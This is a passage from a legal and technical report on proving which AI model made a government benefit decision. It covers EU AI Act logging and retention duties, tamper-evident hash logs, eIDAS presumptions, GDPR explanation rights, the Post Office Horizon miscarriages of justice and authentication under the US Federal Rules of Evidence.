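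The main fix is for the provider to publish its commitment before the auditor draws test cases that are independent of the model and its training data. Luck and colleagues prove that a model that passes this kind of audit has the certified property, within a small margin of error, for cases from the same source. Repeated audits need fresh cases once the provider has learned much of the test set.

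The contractor could publish its commitment to version 2.3 in January, and an audit office could then test the model on claims that arrived in February. The office would have to choose the claims itself and have experienced officials decide them without seeing the model's answers. If the eligibility rules changed in June, the office would need to repeat the test, because the guarantee covers only the kind of claims the office sampled.

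An audit that compares a model's decisions with those of officials could still miss bias that both share. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) argues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often comes from broader social processes and not from the code. If officials have long wrongly disbelieved claimants who report back pain, a model could agree with the officials 99 per cent of the time and repeat their mistake.

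## European Union duties to log, seal and explain

An expert can re-run a model, or check a cryptographic proof of its output, only if the agency saved the exact input, the run settings and a dated commitment to the weights. The European Union's AI Act will require agencies to keep automatic logs of some AI systems, but it does not expressly require a benefit agency's logs to contain any of these. Two other EU laws cover some of what the Act leaves out. The eIDAS Regulation sets out what courts must presume about certain seals, timestamps and ledgers, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to an explanation of some automated decisions.

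### What Article 12 requires

The logging duties cover only the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, lists them. They include systems that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits, so the model in the disability case would normally qualify. The list also covers systems that evaluate employees, which would include Houston's if its statistical model counts as AI. It does not mention scoring research proposals or comparing companies' bids.

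The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log must be able to record events that help to spot a new risk or a substantial modification, follow the product after launch, or monitor its operation.

The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The article has no such list for benefit decisions, and it never mentions weights, hashes or run settings.

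A lawyer could still argue that changes to the weights belong in the log. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change the provider did not plan for when it first assessed the system, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. If a contractor replaced the approved model with a 4-bit copy, the change might well meet that definition. But the argument fails for changes the provider planned. Even where it succeeds, an entry reading "Model version 2.4 installed" might be enough.

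Common practice already goes somewhat further. Current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper. The paper argues that this is still too little where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight rather than a single output. *Record-Keeping*, the appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, recommends a log of each inference, identifiers for the data sets and a run identifier for reconstructing how the model was made.

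Article 12 also has no rule about altering the log. The nearest provision is Article 15(5), which requires a high-risk system to resist unauthorised third parties who try to change its use, outputs or performance. This protects the system's behaviour more clearly than its old records, and an official with a legitimate administrator's account is not an unauthorised third party. An agency could apparently comply with both articles while keeping its log in an ordinary database that its staff can edit.

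### Who keeps the log, and for how long

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. In the benefit case, the contractor would probably be the provider and the agency the deployer. Articles 19 and 26(6) require each to keep the logs it controls for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

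If the agency kept its log of 3 March for exactly six months, it could delete the log on 3 September, two months before the tribunal received the file. The woman's lawyer could argue that a period shorter than the appeal process is not "appropriate" for a system that decides benefits, but the Act does not define the word. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The tribunal might therefore have a full description of version 2.3 but no record that it ran on her claim.

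Some useful records may be under neither party's control. If the contractor's system calls another company's model over the internet, only that company knows which weights produced the output. Article 25(4) requires the contractor and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the contractor needs to comply with the Act. The agency should make sure this agreement covers records of individual runs, since the Act does not expressly require it to.

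Article 25 also affects officials who use a general chatbot, as Fox did to choose grants. Anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties. A benefit office that began assessing claims with an ordinary chatbot could therefore become responsible for the technical documentation as well as the logs.

A regulator can obtain a provider's logs with a reasoned request, but must keep them confidential. These articles give the claimant no such access. But she does learn that the agency used AI, because Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. The American scholars had to go to court to learn that. If the agency loses its logs, each member state decides under Osborne Clarke's text how far it can fine public bodies. The articles on logs do not require a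 court to infer anything from the loss.

### Dates and unfinished standards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the logging duties. According to the National Law Review, it entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems that were already in use before then get more time:

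| System | When the logging duties begin |
|---|---|
| Benefit system first used on or after 2 December 2027 | From its first use |
| Older benefit system whose design then changes significantly | From the change |
| Any other older high-risk system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| AI built into regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, with similar rules for older systems |

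Article 12 therefore did not apply to the refusal of 3 March 2026, and it might not apply to the same system until 2030. For now, the woman has to rely on the GDPR and national law.

The law firm Cobalt attributes the delay to unfinished standards and guidance. The European Commission originally proposed that the start of the duties depend on when these were available, but the final law has fixed dates. Two draft standards deal with logging. ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, was still a draft international standard in 2025. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

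These documents could settle much that Article 12 leaves open. If the Commission lists a European standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. An international standard has this effect only if the EU adopts it in the same way. In the meantime, an agency that wants each log entry to contain the hash of the weights and the run settings should require this in its contract.

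### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log makes later edits detectable even when the agency runs it. The software hashes every decision record, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. For four records with hashes h₁ to h₄, the calculation is:

root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

Suppose the woman's record is the third of eight. To prove that the log contains it, the agency gives the tribunal's expert three hashes: the hash of the fourth record, the combined hash of the first two and the combined hash of the last four. The expert hashes the woman's record herself and combines the result with the other three hashes in the right order. If the final hash matches the published root, the log contains that exact record. This is called an inclusion proof.

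Each time the log doubles in size, the proof needs one more hash. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) decisions, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. The expert does not need to see anybody else's record.

The root changes whenever the agency adds a decision, so the expert also needs a consistency proof, which shows that the new log still contains the old one. If the log grows from 1,048,576 to 2,097,152 entries, the agency supplies the combined hash of the new half. The expert combines the old root with this hash, and if she gets the new root, the old entries are all still there, unchanged and in order. Sizes that divide less evenly need a longer proof, but at this scale it never needs more than about 22 hashes.

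These proofs do not prevent an agency from keeping two logs and showing one to the tribunal and the other to an auditor, because each log would be consistent with its own earlier roots. Outside witnesses, such as a university or an audit office, can prevent this by recording the last root they saw and signing a new one only after checking a consistency proof. If the tribunal accepts only roots signed by two of three witnesses, at least one witness would have to sign both conflicting roots, and an honest witness would refuse to sign the second.

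Witnesses see only hashes, so they learn nothing about the claimants. They protect an entry only after signing a root that covers it. If they sign once a day, a dishonest employee has up to a day to replace the entry unnoticed. Sigstore's public log of model signatures uses the same kind of hash tree.

### Decisions that never reach the log

An inclusion proof cannot show that the log is complete, because a decision that nobody logged has no hash. An official could run a claim three times and log only the refusal, and every proof would still succeed. Finding the other two runs requires a record outside the log.

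Serial numbers are one such record. If the post room, or preferably an outside body, numbers each claim on arrival, an auditor can look for numbers with no decision. The agency can also give each claimant a receipt with her letter, containing a signed promise that the log will include the record. If the record is later missing, the receipt is evidence against the agency. An auditor can also compare the log with the cloud provider's bill. If the bill charges for 10,400 runs and the log has 10,000 entries, the agency has 400 runs to explain, some of them probably tests.

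| Safeguard | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number for each claim | A claim with no logged decision | Extra runs of the same claim |
| Receipt for each claimant | A letter whose record is missing from the log | A run that led to no letter |
| Cloud provider's bill | More runs than log entries | A run on another machine |
| Outside witnesses | An entry deleted after they signed a root | An entry that nobody made |

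Receipts work best against large-scale omissions. Suppose the agency left 100 refusals out of the log and each claimant had an independent 5 per cent chance of checking her receipt. The chance that at least one would discover the omission is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. If the agency left out a single refusal, the chance would be only 5 per cent.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a stricter control for AI agents. An agent cannot carry out a high-risk action directly. It must ask a separate hub, which issues a random identifier for that action, and then collect signed confirmations from independent sources. The hub allows the action only if the confirmations refer to that identifier and satisfy a fixed policy, and it logs its decision. A benefit agency's printing system could similarly require a log receipt before printing a letter. This would stop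 an unlogged benefit refusal from going out, but an official could still run the claim through the model several times before submitting one result.

### SCITT and the proposed receipts

An IETF working group has designed a general way to issue log receipts, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. If the statement meets the service's registration policy, the service adds it to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt with proof of the entry. The design is mainly for software supply chains, but an agency could use it to register an approved model in January and a decision in March. The service can hold a dishonest issuer to its statement but does not have to establish that the statement is true.

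Several individuals have submitted narrower drafts for AI receipts. Tsyrulnikov's draft covers models in protected hardware, and others cover the actions of AI agents and access control between machines. None is an adopted standard.

The draft on enforcement receipts submitted to the IETF acknowledges that a valid signature does not show when the issuer signed a receipt, because the issuer chooses the timestamp. Even if the issuer links each receipt to the previous one by hash, it can still leave a decision out of the chain. To find an omission, the draft says, a checker has to compare the receipts with a record that the issuer does not produce.

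The draft's "outcome" field records only whether the issuer's software let the request through to the model or blocked it. A valid receipt for the woman's claim could therefore show "ALLOWED" without including the recommendation to refuse. The receipt identifies the model only by a name, such as "gpt-4o". If a contract required only "signed receipts", the agency could end up with these receipts and no evidence of the model's answer.

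### Keeping records and erasing them

The GDPR requires an agency to delete personal data it no longer needs, and the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise. Deleting an entry from an append-only log would break the later proofs, so the usual solution is to keep the decision record in ordinary storage and log only a hash computed from the record and a long random number. When the retention period ends, the agency deletes the record and the number but leaves the hash.

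Without the random number, a record that contained one of 50,000 known claimant numbers and the word "refuse" or "grant" would have only 100,000 possible versions, and an ordinary laptop could hash them all in about a second. The enforcement-receipt draft at the IETF tells organisations to treat the hash of a request as potentially personal data. It suggests hashing with a secret key, but notes that outsiders could not then reproduce the hash themselves. An agency could avoid this problem by sending each claimant her own random number with her letter.

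After the agency deletes the record, the log can still prove that an entry existed by a certain date, but not what it contained. The agency should also log each deletion and the rule that required it. Otherwise, an auditor could not easily tell routine erasure from the destruction of an embarrassing file.

Despite the duty to erase, the GDPR allows an agency to keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation or to handle a legal claim. If the agency no longer needs the data but a claimant needs it for a legal claim, she can ask the agency to restrict its use of the data instead of deleting it. The woman's lawyer should ask for this as soon as she appeals, while the log of 3 March still exists.

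### What eIDAS presumes

The eIDAS Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2014 and extended to electronic ledgers in 2024, partly governs how much weight a tribunal gives a signed log or timestamp. It gives special legal effect to "qualified" tools, which come from providers that a national authority supervises and puts on an official trusted list.

| Qualified tool | What a court presumes | What remains open in the benefit case |
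|---|---|---|
| Electronic seal | The data is intact and its stated origin is correct | Whether version 2.3 wrote the recommendation |
| Electronic timestamp | The date and time are accurate and the data is intact | Whether somebody rewrote the text before getting the timestamp |
| Electronic ledger | The records are intact and in their true, unique chronological order | Whether somebody left out a decision |

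Presumptions like these move the burden of proof to the person who disputes the record. If the printout carries the agency's seal, the woman would have to offer evidence that somebody changed it after it was sealed, perhaps by showing that a thief had the sealing key. But the presumption does not extend to whether the contents are true. If a contractor seals a record that falsely names version 2.3, the court will presume that the contractor issued the false statement and that nobody has altered it since.

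An agency does not have to use qualified tools. Courts in the EU may not reject a seal, timestamp or ledger as evidence merely because it is electronic or lacks qualified status. But without that status the presumption does not apply, and the agency must prove that its system was reliable. One or more qualified providers must create and manage a qualified ledger, so an agency cannot get the presumption just by running a hash tree on its own server.

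For most agencies, a qualified timestamp on each day's root would be a good start. One timestamp covers all the records under the root, so this is much cheaper than stamping every decision separately. An expert could then use an inclusion proof to connect the woman's record to a root whose date is presumed accurate. The agency would still be keeping its own log, so the timestamp would not replace outside witnesses or show that the log contained every decision.

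### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person demand an explanation when an agency relies on a listed high-risk system for a decision that significantly affects them. The agency must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, even if a human official made the final choice. Article 86 does not entitle the person to the log, the weights or the run settings.

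It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Omnibus postponed the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2026. An agency could object that the category of high-risk systems has no legal effect until December 2027. It could also cite Article 111, which generally exempts the operators of older high-risk systems from the Act until the design changes significantly or the 2030 deadline arrives.

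The GDPR right already applies, and the main ruling on it is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had found, using an automated credit assessment, that she could not afford it. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

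An Austrian court had to decide what information the firm still had to give her. Its expert thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had given her for each factor and the ranges behind those values. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

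The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt this list, but held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the real assessment differed from the one the firm had described, the firm had to explain how it had reached the real result.

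The words "actually applied" should help a claimant if the agency ran a compressed model but explained the approved one. They may also make record-keeping more important. An agency must rerun the same model with the changed report before it can say "the model would have recommended a grant if your second report had confirmed the injury". If it has lost the weights or the prompt template, it cannot reliably make that claim.

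This GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so the official's signature on the refusal letter is an obstacle for the woman. In an earlier case, from 2023, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on it. She could argue by analogy that the official simply followed the recommendation. She would need evidence of how the official worked, which a seal or hash cannot provide.

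### Trade secrets and what a court may inspect

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets limited what it had to tell CK. Austrian law supported the firm by generally denying access to personal data when disclosure would endanger a business secret. The Court held that a country cannot decide in advance how to balance secrecy against access. A company that claims secrecy must give the allegedly protected information to the court or the data-protection authority, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much, if any, the other party may see.

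The Houston court, by contrast, allowed the school district to keep SAS's method secret if it stopped using the scores for dismissals. Under the EU ruling, a vendor can keep a secret from the claimant but cannot decide for itself to withhold it from the judge.

The Court did not say whether the secret material includes a model's weights. A vendor could argue that it only has to hand over information that belongs in an explanation, and that billions of numbers explain nothing. The claimant could reply that the judge must check the explanation against evidence of the run to tell whether it describes what was "actually applied". The Court left the amount of disclosure to case-by-case balancing. Data-protection authorities may be a better route to the technical evidence, because they have a separate power under the GDPR to obtain all the information they need for their work.

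A tribunal could reasonably ask first for the log entry, the prompt template, the exact input and any timestamps or attestations. These records are small and bear directly on which system ran. The tribunal would need the model's weights only if its expert had to repeat the run.

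## The Post Office Horizon cases and the presumption that computers work

A tribunal that obtains the log entry, the input and the timestamps for a decision still has to trust whoever kept them. In the Post Office cases, courts in England and Wales convicted people of theft and false accounting using records from Horizon, accounting software that the Post Office and its contractor Fujitsu controlled and said was reliable. Horizon contained no AI. According to Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024), the Post Office prosecuted an estimated 736 people between 2000 and 2014. Many went to prison, and four killed themselves.

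### How a branch came to owe money

Subpostmasters ran local branches under contract with the Post Office, often alongside a shop of their own. Every four or five weeks they counted their cash and stock and typed the totals into Horizon, which compared them with its own records. If a branch had less than Horizon's records showed, the subpostmaster had to make up the difference with her own money, though she could ask for time to pay if the shortfall was more than £150.

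In *Alan Bates and Others v Post Office Limited*, Mr Justice Fraser (2019) answered 15 questions about Horizon in a claim brought by a group of subpostmasters. He found that subpostmasters could not record a dispute in the system, because its designers had deliberately left out a button for this. A branch also could not open for the next accounting period until its subpostmaster had completed a statement based on Horizon's figures. Fraser said that nobody can be criticised for "accepting" an entry when they have no choice, so a completed statement was weak evidence that the subpostmaster agreed with the figures. A benefit agency could create equally weak evidence of human review by making officials tick "I have reviewed this recommendation" before they can print a letter.

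### Software errors and remote changes

Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls many times. He described the first version of Horizon, which ran until 2010, as "not remotely robust". He thought the second, which ran until 2017, did not justify the Post Office's confidence in it, but accepted that the version in use in 2019 was far better. The Post Office's own expert conceded there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs that had caused lasting errors in branch accounts.

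One subpostmaster, Mr Latif, moved £2,000 from one terminal to another, and the money disappeared from the accounts. The Post Office, which had trusted him to train other subpostmasters, said this could not have happened if he had followed the right steps, but Fraser believed Mr Latif.

Fujitsu's staff could also insert, edit or delete a branch's transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. Fujitsu's witnesses at first denied that a former employee, Richard Roll, could have inserted transactions this way, but accepted shortly before the trial that he was right. Horizon's chief architect confirmed that a transaction inserted this way would look as though the subpostmaster had made it.

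Fujitsu's records were too poor to establish how often this had happened. Before 2009, it kept no logs of what its most powerful users did. From then until July 2015, the logs recorded only when they logged on and off, and both sides' experts thought the later logs were of little use too. Staff used one especially powerful role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or about once every working day. The whole support team had this role for years, although Fujitsu's internal documents said it should not. The logs cannot rule out that someone used the role to falsify a particular branch's account, though these figures do not show that anyone did.

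### The sealed audit store

Horizon kept a protected record called the audit store. The system wrote each entry once, and people could read it afterwards but were not supposed to be able to change it. The store included the keys that the subpostmaster or an assistant pressed at the counter. Fraser considered it the best evidence of what had happened in a branch.

The Post Office did not consult the full audit data before deciding how to handle discrepancies. It relied on other sources, including Credence, a management reporting system that did not provide a record of keystrokes. The accountancy firm E&Y had warned in 2011 that some users could change Credence reports without a documented request, test or approval.

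A case at the Lepton branch in October 2012 shows why the choice of record mattered. A customer paid a telephone bill of £76.09, and the payment was then reversed in the accounts. Credence recorded the subpostmaster as having made the reversal, and the Post Office charged him that amount. He paid but denied making the reversal, and he brought in a forensic accountant because he feared for his reputation. When a Fujitsu engineer checked the audit data, it showed that the subpostmaster had not made the reversal.

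Fujitsu charged the Post Office hundreds of pounds for each audit data request above a yearly allowance, which may have discouraged staff from asking. Fraser held that cost was no excuse when somebody's job was at stake, and that the Post Office should certainly have consulted the data in any dispute that led to a prosecution. The Post Office's lawyer had objected to "cracking open" a sealed store hundreds of times a day. Fraser replied that the seal was there to stop people changing the data, not reading it.

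Fraser listed gaps and duplicate entries in the audit store among the failures of Horizon's controls. The keystrokes could help show what a subpostmaster had done, but an investigator might still need Fujitsu's technical records to find out why the balance was wrong.

### What the Post Office failed to disclose

Fujitsu recorded faults in tickets for individual incidents and in error logs that described known problems and how to deal with them. In February 2006 a Fujitsu employee wrote that one problem had been "around for years" and affected a number of branches most weeks. Fujitsu staff sometimes debated whether to tell the Post Office or subpostmasters about a problem.

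The claimants' expert and his team examined about 7,500 of these documents, almost ten times as many as the Post Office's expert did. Fujitsu produced another 5,000 error logs in September 2019, months after the trial and too late for Fraser to consider them. The original tickets mattered because the summaries were unreliable. Fujitsu's staff sometimes closed a ticket under a misleading code even though the ticket itself showed that there had been no user error.

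Fraser's findings concerned the system, not the guilt or innocence of any individual. In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal considered the convictions of 42 former subpostmasters whom the Post Office had prosecuted between 2003 and 2013. It quashed 39 of the convictions.

It did so because the prosecutions had been an abuse of process on two grounds, as Guildhall Chambers explains. The first was that a fair trial had been impossible. A prosecutor must investigate reasonable lines of inquiry and disclose material that might undermine its case or help the defence. The Post Office knew there were doubts about Horizon but did not investigate them properly or give the defendants full and accurate information. It treated a shortfall on Horizon as a proven loss and in effect reversed the burden of proof by leaving the accused to show that no money was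 missing.

The second ground was that the prosecutions were an affront to the public conscience. A court can stop a case on this ground because of how the prosecutor behaved, even if a fair trial is still possible. New Law Journal's *Post Office at fault for miscarriage of justice* (2021) reports that the court called the failures of investigation and disclosure "egregious".

The successful appellants did not have to identify the bug behind each shortfall, whereas TRAX had to connect the Army's AI reports to a particular error and could not do so. A criminal defendant is in a stronger position because the prosecution has to prove its case. But the three remaining appeals failed because the court found that those prosecutions had not depended on the reliability of Horizon's data.

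Parliament passed an act in 2024 to quash the remaining convictions that depended on Horizon. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* puts the number at around 900, including cases brought by other prosecutors. It also reports that in May 2026 the Post Office was contesting three appeals over older branch software, and the body investigating possible miscarriages of justice was reviewing about 30 more such cases.

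### Section 69 and the presumption

Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who wanted to rely on a computer record had to show that the computer had worked. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 imposed two conditions, which the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out:

- There must be no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate.
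- The computer must have been operating properly at all material times, or any fault must not have affected the accuracy of the document.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on changes to the law, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. It concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and from 2000 the courts applied a common-law presumption that a computer had been operating correctly. A defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the software may not have been working correctly, and the prosecution must then prove that it was.

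Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* calls for urgent reform and cites the barrister Paul Marshall, who thinks the Law Commission made a "colossal" error. He says the Commission wrongly assumed that operators can see most computer errors and cause most of them. A subpostmaster could not see a fault in Horizon's central systems, and a shortfall looked the same on her screen whether a bug or a theft had caused it. The article adds that the Post Office had argued for the repeal.

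In theory, a subpostmaster needed only enough evidence to raise a doubt, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence. She could print her own branch's transaction logs, but they were available for only 42 days, later extended to 60. Those logs would not have shown that another branch had reported the same problem, or that someone at Fujitsu had inserted a transaction. To obtain the error logs, she had to know enough to ask for them. Challengers in the US Court of Federal Claims have faced the same difficulty.

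Keeping section 69 might not have prevented the convictions. The Post Office would have had to call someone to say that Horizon was working properly, and a Fujitsu witness might have said so. The defence could at least have cross-examined that witness and asked to see the known errors. In a press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice attributes the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argues that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court. But it accepts that a change could make it easier for defendants to question computer evidence.

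### The 2025 call for evidence

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption between 21 January and 15 April 2025. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, and expressly included AI and algorithms:

| Covered by the proposed reform | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Accounting programs such as Horizon | Text messages, emails and social media posts |
| Automated fraud or plagiarism detection | Digital photographs and video |
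| Automated reports based on entries in devices, such as hospital handsets | Breathalyser readouts and reports of data extracted from phones |

The Ministry wanted this limit because so many prosecutions now involve digital evidence. If prosecutors had to prove that every phone and camera worked, ordinary trials could take much longer. But the limit may be hard to apply. In July 2026 the government announced plans for police to use AI to review and summarise evidence, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. The proposed reform would not cover a suspect's text messages, but it would presumably cover an AI summary of them if a prosecutor relied on it in court.

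Restoring section 69 would not suit AI well, because a language model can work exactly as its makers intended and still give a wrong answer. *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025) argues that both section 69 and the presumption are out of date, since police and prosecutors now use systems whose outputs are probabilities. It proposes a three-tier framework and would put the burden on the prosecution. Computer Weekly reports that Stephen Mason, co-editor of a legal text on electronic evidence, has campaigned to abolish the presumption.

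The government has been slow to decide. In September 2026 the Ministry was still promising to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". The presumption appears to remain in force, though a member of the House of Lords has proposed an amendment to change it. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

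The review covers only criminal trials. It could help the woman in the hypothetical benefit case if the agency prosecuted her for fraud because a model had flagged her claim, but it would not directly change the rules for her appeal against the refusal.

### An unaltered record and a correct one

Suppose a customer deposits £200 in cash and a bug records the deposit twice. The till held £1,000 beforehand and now holds £1,200, but the accounts show £1,400. The subpostmaster appears to be £200 short.

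If the system had signed both entries, sealed them in a log and obtained an outside timestamp for each, every check would succeed. The seal would prove that nobody had changed the second entry since the system recorded it, but not that a second deposit had taken place. The EU's presumption for qualified seals would not help the subpostmaster, because the data would be intact.

Ordinary bookkeeping checks might not reveal the mistake either. In double-entry accounts, each transaction appears in two columns that should balance, so a mistake in only one column is easy to find. If the bug duplicates both halves of the deposit, the columns still balance. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the accounts with outside evidence, such as the customer's receipt or the cash in the till. The subpostmasters' cash counts were such a check, but when a count differed from Horizon's figure, the Post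 Office assumed that Horizon was right.

The five questions about the benefit refusal have close equivalents for a branch account:

| Question | What better cryptography could have shown | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Which software did the Post Office approve? | The hash of the approved version | Whether that version had known bugs |
| Did that version run? | An attestation of what the computers had loaded | Whether it calculated correctly |
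| What did the subpostmaster enter? | Which entries she had signed with her own key | Whether a bug had changed an entry before she signed it |
| Did anyone alter the record later? | Any change after sealing | Whether the entry was right when the system sealed it |
| Was the record complete, and did anyone use it? | Some gaps, through sequence numbers and outside witnesses | Whether investigators consulted it before accusing her |

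Cryptography would probably have helped most against remote changes. If each subpostmaster had kept a signing key on her own card, Fujitsu's staff could not have inserted an entry under her signature without that card. If Fujitsu had stored the keys on its servers, however, staff with enough access might have been able to sign entries with them.

Only Fujitsu's error logs could have shown whether other branches had the same unexplained loss, and only its access records could have shown which employees had changed a branch's data. Signatures could have protected both kinds of record from later editing, but they could not have replaced the access logs that Fujitsu did not keep before 2009, or corrected a ticket that wrongly blamed the user.

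The woman's lawyer should therefore ask for more than the record of her own claim. The lawyer needs the contractor's fault reports for the months around 3 March, including faults it discovered later, and the original tickets as well as any summary. The lawyer also needs a list of the people who could change the prompt, the model or the stored output, and a log of what they did.

Her expert should see everything the agency's expert sees. Fraser criticised the Post Office's expert for relying on information from a Fujitsu engineer that the claimants' expert had not received. The engineer did not give evidence at the trial, so the claimants' lawyers could not cross-examine him.

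## Authenticating machine output under the US Federal Rules of Evidence

In a US federal trial, whoever offers a computer record must first show that it is what they claim it is, whereas English criminal courts presume that a computer was working until somebody raises a doubt. The US standard is low, and the Federal Rules of Evidence may even let a contractor authenticate a hardware attestation with a signed certificate instead of a witness. The rules on whether the model's advice should be believed are separate and unsettled.

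### Which agency cases the rules reach

Many challenges to agency decisions never involve these rules. When a court reviews the administrative record, the parties argue about what belongs in the agency's file, as they did in the TRAX case. At agency hearings, the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how federal agencies make decisions, allows almost any relevant document as evidence, so an administrative law judge hearing a benefit appeal could accept the printout without formal proof of its origin.

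Administrative law judges have their own concerns about forgery. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the Justice Department has sent them a pilot survey about fabricated documents, such as fake reports supporting benefit claims, and about whether they need a rule or more training.

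The Federal Rules of Evidence apply when a court finds the facts itself, as in a fraud prosecution or a damages suit. Some statutes also give people a fresh trial of an agency's decision, including shops that the government bars from accepting SNAP benefits (federal food aid). In *Loma Deli Grocery Corp. v. United States* (2021), the court suggested that an algorithm's output would need an expert report to authenticate it, but the underlying data would not. The case appears in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the online edition of the Texas Law Review.

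Suppose the woman sues the contractor in federal court, alleging that it ran a cheaper model on her disability claim. The contractor offers the attestation record of 3 March to prove that it ran version 2.3.

### A low threshold

Under Rule 901(a), the contractor needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what the contractor claims it is. A judge who doubts that claim should still admit the record if a jury could reasonably accept it. For most other questions of admissibility, the judge must find that the necessary facts are more likely than not to be true.

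The difficulty depends on what the contractor claims. An engineer can easily identify a file she copied from the server. It is harder to show that version 2.3 wrote this recommendation from this input, because nobody saw it happen. Grimm, Capra and Joseph (2023), three specialists in evidence law, consider the rule flexible enough for electronic evidence, but add that a party may still have to convince the court that nobody altered or hacked the data and that it came from a particular source.

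Rule 901(b) lists examples of sufficient proof, including testimony from a witness with knowledge and, in Rule 901(b)(9), evidence "describing a process or system and showing that it produces ..." (U.S. Code, 2011). Under the committee's original note, reproduced in Justia's *Rule 902*, courts may also take judicial notice of a system's accuracy, which means accepting it without proof. Courts already do this for distances on Google Maps. Attestation is much less familiar, so the contractor will probably have to explain it.

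### Certificates in place of witnesses

Since December 2017, a party has been able to authenticate some electronic evidence with a written certificate instead of paying to bring a witness to court. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system. Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* gives the examples of web pages, app data and a security system's entry and exit records. A qualified person must certify that the system produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device such as a phone or hard drive, and the copy is usually checked by hash. Both rules require the party to give the other side notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

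The contractor could use Rule 902(13) for the attestation and Rule 902(14) for a copy of the server's disk. A technician would hash the original disk and the copy and certify that the hashes match. This would show that the copy is exact, but the hashes would still match if somebody had replaced the weights in October, before the technician copied the disk in November.

Neither certificate makes a court presume that the data is intact, as a qualified seal does in the European Union. The woman could still dispute the record at trial, and the jury could reject it.

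### Nineteen opinions in six years

*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* found only 19 federal opinions that discussed authentication under that rule between 1 January 2020 and 1 April 2026. The search covered written opinions in two commercial databases, so it missed cases in which the judge admitted evidence without writing about it. Courts found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible in 12 of the 19 cases. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two.

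Thirteen of the opinions mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge as another way to authenticate the evidence. Such a witness may not need to understand the technology. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a federal appeals court accepted evidence from a woman who had used an Apple AirTag to track missing mail, although she did not know how it worked internally.

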